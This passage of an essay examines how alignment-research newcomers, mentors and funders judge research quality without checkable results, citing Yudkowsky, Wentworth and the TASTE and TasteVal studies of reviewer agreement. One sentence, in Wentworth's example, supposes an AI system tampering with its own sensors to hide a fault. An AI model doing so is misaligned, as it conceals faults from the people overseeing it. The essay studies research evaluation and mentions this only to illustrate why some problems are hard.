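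Replacing intuition with a formula would not solve this. Kahneman and Klein describe an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with mechanical ones, such as those from a statistical formula. The mechanical judgements were better in 63 studies, the experts' were better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. But building a formula requires a reliable measure of success, many similar past cases, and fairly stable conditions. Researchers have these for some benchmark failures, but not for judging whether a new, more capable model is safe.

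A good mentor can correct a newcomer's judgement in minutes, as Bourne's trainer corrected her plugging. But the trainer knew the right answer, while an alignment mentor may have only an opinion. A newcomer who learns to anticipate a mentor's opinions will learn which experiments are informative and which ideas have already failed, but will also pick up any of the mentor's uncorrected mistakes. Working with several mentors who disagree would make the newcomer less likely to adopt those mistakes.

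Klein's "premortem" is another partial substitute for results. Before a project starts, the team imagines that it has ended in disaster, and everyone spends two minutes writing down the reasons. The exercise brings out doubts that people might otherwise keep to themselves, but it cannot show which doubts are right.

Newcomers can get somewhat faster feedback on their judgement by writing down what they expect before each experiment, including other people's. Someone who did this for five experiments a week would have about 60 results by the end of a three-month fellowship. That is enough to show whether they can predict the results of experiments on today's models, but not whether those experiments matter.

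## How newcomers are judged when results are hard to check

Employers and funders have to decide which newcomers to take on and keep, and whose ideas to back. If they can check results, they can wait a few weeks to see whose work succeeds. Otherwise, they have to rely on degrees, past achievements and reputation, or on what experienced colleagues think of the work.

Bletchley's recruiters relied on degrees and recommendations, and sometimes chose badly. But once recruits started work, their managers could see whose methods produced keys. John Herivel's colleagues, for example, could judge his idea for attacking Enigma by its success.

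Managers can also judge researchers by their results too soon. In the autumn of 1941, a manager who looked only at results might have moved the Tunny researchers to other work shortly before they succeeded. Until January 1942, the case for keeping them depended on someone's opinion of the researchers and the problem. People who work on the hardest questions in alignment may have to be judged that way for years.

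### Yudkowsky's doubts about outside talent

In his 2022 essay for MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Yudkowsky writes that a funder cannot pay recognised geniuses from other fields $5 million each and expect great alignment work. He gives three reasons. People who do brilliant work with quick feedback may not do equally well without it. They chose fields where others would easily recognise their talent, even if it was needed more elsewhere. Whatever ability alignment requires is probably rare, so most of them will lack it.

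He adds that these people could not tell good alignment work from bad, and that their funders couldn't either unless he evaluated everything himself. He thinks the field lacks a "recognition function" for real progress, so a billion dollars would buy mostly noise. But he concedes that very talented people have a better chance than someone picked at random, especially if they are in their twenties, interested in the problem and have done the reading.

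His doubt that skill carries over is plausible, as Tiltman's flawed cipher for the Army in India suggests. But a funder does not need most geniuses to succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that one recognised genius in fifty could do great alignment work, compared with one ordinary graduate in a thousand. A funder who hired a hundred geniuses would expect two successes, which might be well worth the money. However, the other 98 would also produce clever, confident papers, and the funder would have to work out which two people to follow.

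Yudkowsky's case against hiring geniuses therefore depends mainly on his claim that almost nobody can recognise good work. He exempts himself, and outsiders have no results they could use to check whether he is right to do so. He would count someone as a peer if they could have written his essay from scratch without prompting. That standard favours people who reach his conclusions, although he expects some of them to be wrong and values the ability to find the mistakes.

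### How funding can favour easier problems

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, describes in *The Field of AI Alignment* how a field could concentrate on the wrong problems even if its funders behave sensibly. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each get a few months of support. Alice works on how to make a model reveal what it knows when people cannot check its answers. She learns a lot about why this is hard, realises she is making no progress and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. He produces some small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him.

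If funders reward visible progress, several rounds of funding could shift a whole field toward easier problems, even if nobody prefers them. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easier ones. In each round, 20% of the people on hard problems show enough progress to continue, compared with 80% of the others. After two rounds, 2 people are left on hard problems and 32 on easier ones.

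The same thing would happen if the hard problems were hopeless and Alice was right to leave. Wentworth accepts that easier problems could be the right ones. He thinks they mostly aren't, but he assumes this and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments.

He also thinks many newcomers turn away from hard problems before funding has any effect. His third character, Carol, notices that a system able to tamper with its own sensors could hide a fault completely, which would remove the feedback she was counting on to fix it. She sees no way to begin, so she goes back to an easier problem and then finds a reason for it. She might say that a partial solution will still help, or that future AI systems can deal with the rest.

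This part of his account is hard to test, because a researcher who chose the easier problem for one of those reasons after careful thought would give Wentworth the same explanation as someone making excuses.

Wentworth would recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics PhD graduate and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. In his experience, such people see ways to start on the hard problems. But Bob also felt he was making progress. Without results, a funder has to trust Wentworth's judgement that the physicists' starting points are real and Bob's are not. Physicists also often come from the sort of field Yudkowsky warns about, where good feedback made their ability easy to recognise.

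Funders could count citations instead of relying on anyone's personal judgement. *TastyBench* (2025), by Parv Mahajan and colleagues, tests whether AI models can recognise good research. It ranks 38 papers on training language models by their average monthly citations over their first 15 months, and treats that ranking as the correct answer. Citations are quick to count, but they mainly show which papers other researchers noticed. If Wentworth is right about alignment, papers on easier problems would be cited often.

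### How often experienced researchers agree

The more hopeful view is that experienced researchers can recognise good work even when no test can show whether it is good, because judging work is often easier than producing it. A reader may see that an experiment lacks a proper comparison without being able to design a better experiment. If this view is right, experienced researchers should usually agree about which of two proposals is better.

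In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected human judgements of research proposals to use as the standard for testing whether AI models can judge proposals. They started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, and the team added some questions of its own. The team kept 45 questions, and the model wrote 80 new proposals for each. Automated grading and a final selection with some human guidance reduced these to three per question, or 135 in all.

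Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals, with four raters for each question. They scored the proposals as if they were mentors choosing projects for the next group of fellows. A score of 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, and 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. They also recorded their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four raters for each question then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements before revising its scores.

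Baig and colleagues compared each person's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. The table shows how often the researchers agreed on pairs of proposals written for the same question.

| Rater's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
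| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All ratings | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, experienced researchers agreed barely more often than they would by chance. The improvement that Baig and colleagues emphasise, from 53% to 68%, came from combining discussion with excluding every judgement the rater wasn't strongly confident about. Discussion alone did not raise agreement overall. It may have helped people recognise which of their opinions deserved confidence, since averaging two partners' original scores did no better than using one confident person's score. But the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons, so luck could have moved it by more than ten percentage points.

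Baig and colleagues then looked for clearer cases. When a strongly confident rater's scores for two proposals differed by at least two points, agreement rose to 83%, though only 18 comparisons qualified. To get more comparisons, they included proposals written for different questions, and agreement on those rose from 64% to 79%. When raters were only moderately confident, a two-point difference didn't help, and agreement on proposals for different questions was 56%.

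These conditions left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten appearances. This reduced the set to 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%. The estimate could have been from 70% to 82%, depending on which pairs they removed. On the 50 pairs where a single outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

The filtering removed most of the hard cases. Fewer than 2% of the usable comparisons after discussion had both strong confidence and a two-point difference. Funders often have to choose between two applicants who both seem fairly good, and on such proposals the researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance. Their judgement appears more useful for separating the best proposals from the worst.

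Experts may well do better in practice than these raters did. The raters had about six minutes alone with each proposal and four more to discuss it. Every proposal came from the same model and had already survived several rounds of selection, so the proposals probably differed less than those from a varied group of applicants would. An AI model's classification of 129 disagreements suggests that more time would have resolved some of them. In 17%, one person had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. But more reading time might not settle the 23% that came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, or the 21% that came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

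AI models were no better at predicting these preferences. Of the 19 that Baig and colleagues tested on the 92 pairs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best with 60%, about what the luckiest of 19 guessers would score. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned more, which suggests some real ability. It scored 69% on pairs of proposals for different questions but only 31% on pairs for the same question, where models tended to reward the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (2026) describes a November rerun with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

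### Agreement is not accuracy

Even perfect agreement would not show that the researchers were right, because nobody carried out the 135 proposals to see which were worth doing. For many of them, finding out might take years.

Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and two reviewers make mistakes independently. If each is right 80% of the time, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so they agree 68% of the time, which is less often than each is right. But if both prefer fashionable topics, and fashion is unrelated to quality, they could agree 68% or even 100% of the time while each is right only half the time.

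The ten researchers all came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, so they had probably learned some of the same ideas about what good research looks like. One person supplied the reference answer for 38 of the 92 pairs and another supplied 27, so a newcomer could do well on TASTE largely by learning those two people's preferences.

In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also ran a small experiment in a real selection meeting. They submitted two proposals written by a language model, the best of 40, alongside proposals from researchers at Anthropic and two other organisations. Nobody noticed that a model had written them. The reviewers ranked one last and the other 37th out of 74. The proposal ranked 37th may have been as good as a typical professional's, or the reviewers may not have been able to tell the difference in the time they had. Baig and colleagues think both are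 partly true, but it is impossible to tell from the ranking how much each contributed.

### How many comparisons it takes

A reviewer who is only slightly better than chance can be useful, but only over many comparisons. Suppose a funder starts with even odds on which of two newcomers is the better researcher. In each comparison, a reviewer looks at one new piece of work from each and correctly names the better researcher with probability *p*, independently of the other comparisons. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the funder needs 20 decibans, Turing's logarithmic unit of evidence.

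A correct verdict adds 10 log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) decibans in favour of the better newcomer, and a wrong one subtracts the same amount. The average gain per comparison is therefore

(2p − 1) × 10 log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

At 77% accuracy, for example, each verdict is worth 5.2 decibans. Correct verdicts outnumber wrong ones by 54 in every hundred, so the average gain per verdict is 0.54 × 5.2, or 2.8 decibans.

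| Reviewer's accuracy | Average gain per comparison (decibans) | Comparisons needed for 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.09 | about 230 |
| 68% | 1.2 | about 17 |
| 77% | 2.8 | about 7 |
| 99% | 19.6 | about 1 |

A manager in the last row is in almost the same position as one who could judge codebreakers by the messages they decrypted. The first row is nearly useless, because 230 comparisons would take more than 57 years if each newcomer finishes a project every three months.

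TASTE does not establish which row applies to alignment research. Its figures of 68% and 77% measure agreement on selected proposals, and the accuracy of those judgments could be higher or lower.

The table's figures are also optimistic because the better researcher does not always produce the better project. Suppose the better of two newcomers produces the better project 70% of the time, and a reviewer recognises the better project 77% of the time. The reviewer then picks the better newcomer only 61% of the time, and the funder needs about 49 comparisons instead of 7. Even with a reviewer who never misjudged a project, the funder would need about 14. Codebreaking managers also had to deal with luck, but they could observe many more attempts.

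Shared bias is a more serious problem because more comparisons don't remove it. If there is a 10% chance that the reviewers' common idea of good research favours the wrong newcomer, the odds that their preferred newcomer is the better one can never exceed 9 to 1 (9.5 decibans), even after enough comparisons to be sure which one they prefer. A funder who treated every verdict as independent would wrongly believe that the odds had reached 100 to 1 after about seven comparisons at 77% accuracy. The odds could actually reach 100 to 1 only if the chance of such a bias were below about 1%.

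### Better ways to choose people

The simplest improvement is to use several reviewers. If three reviewers make independent mistakes, their majority is right 78% of the time when each is right 70% of the time, but only 57% when each is right 55% of the time. Adding reviewers therefore helps most when each is already fairly good. Baig and colleagues' raters gained nothing from simple averaging, as one would expect if most of their judgements were close to guesses.

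Their results suggest a better procedure. Reviewers should first score the work separately, so that their opinions are independent, and record their confidence. They should then discuss their disagreements and score the work again. If no reviewer ends up strongly confident, the funder should treat the candidates as roughly tied. The evidence for this procedure is one small study of proposals, which shows only that it produces more agreement. Reviewers from different backgrounds would be less likely to share a bias, but they would probably also agree less.

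Employers can rely less on opinion if they set tasks with known answers. They can plant a fault in a model and ask an applicant to find it, or ask for a training method and measure how well it works. When Chen and colleagues scored published researchers' methods in this way, some failed, so a publication record doesn't guarantee that an applicant will do well. However, those researchers had worked without seeing any scores.

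*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) shows how an employer might score more than technical skill. On eight open-ended AI research problems, 20 models designed experiments one after another and drew conclusions from the results. The same AI coding agent ran every model's experiments, so differences in programming ability did not affect the comparison. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 reached experts' scores with less than half as much experimental computing.

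Models do very well at research judgement when the score comes from experimental results, but poorly on TASTE, where the score comes from researchers' opinions. One explanation is that designing experiments for a given problem is a different skill from judging which problems are worth working on. Another is that the opinions in TASTE are so unreliable that even good judgement would not earn a high score. The two studies used different problems and mostly different models, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

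For hiring, a test like Sherburn's would be fairer than relying on reputation, but it wouldn't test how well applicants choose problems. It would also need many tasks, because a single one would reveal little about an applicant. Even with eight tasks, the estimate of Opus 5.5's computing efficiency ranged from 1.15 to 4.37 times the expert standard. Employers would have to keep the tasks secret, as Sherburn does, or applicants could prepare for them. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) makes a similar distinction about which work to hand over to AI. Auditing games and resistance to jailbreaks are easy to score, but people must still decide which scores are worth improving, and it is hard to score whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

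A paid trial project shows reviewers more than a proposal or an interview does, including whether a newcomer notices mistakes, abandons a bad idea and reports an awkward result honestly. The case for trials in alignment rests mostly on this reasoning, because fellowships, which are in effect long trials, mainly report papers and jobs. A trial can also mislead reviewers. In Wentworth's example, Alice and Bob each did a trial, and Bob looked better because he had chosen the easier problem.

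An employer could avoid some of this by giving every candidate the same problem and asking them to explain which approaches failed and why. Alice's account of why her problem is hard might be worth more than Bob's small result. Reviewers would still have to judge whether she was right, but they could check parts of her account, for instance by trying an approach she rejected.

Employers can also score the predictions that newcomers write down before each experiment, but it can take months to tell two newcomers apart. Suppose one predicts 70% of results correctly and the other 60%, and their mistakes are independent. An employer who knows those two rates, but not which newcomer has which, would need about 104 experiments on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 on who is the better predictor. At five experiments a week, that is about five months. This is much quicker than waiting to see whose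 career turns out well, but it doesn't test how well newcomers choose problems.

Funders could test their reviewers in the same way. Before choosing projects, each reviewer would predict which proposals would produce a clear result, or one that other teams could reproduce. The funder would then support the favourites and a few randomly chosen rejected proposals, to check whether the reviewers had turned down good work. The test would be slow and expensive, since a project in Anthropic's fellowship takes four months and can use about $60,000 of computing. But it would help show whether the agreement that TASTE measures reflects accuracy, at least for questions that experiments can answer within a few months.

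Yudkowsky suggests separating rewards for past work from funding for future work. A funder would credibly promise large rewards to anyone who produces good alignment research, and pay only after seeing it. The funder would not need to guess which newcomers will succeed, and someone with no reputation could earn a reward. Yudkowsky has only slightly more hope for this approach than for hiring geniuses. Someone must still recognise the good work, and researchers without savings need an income until they are paid.
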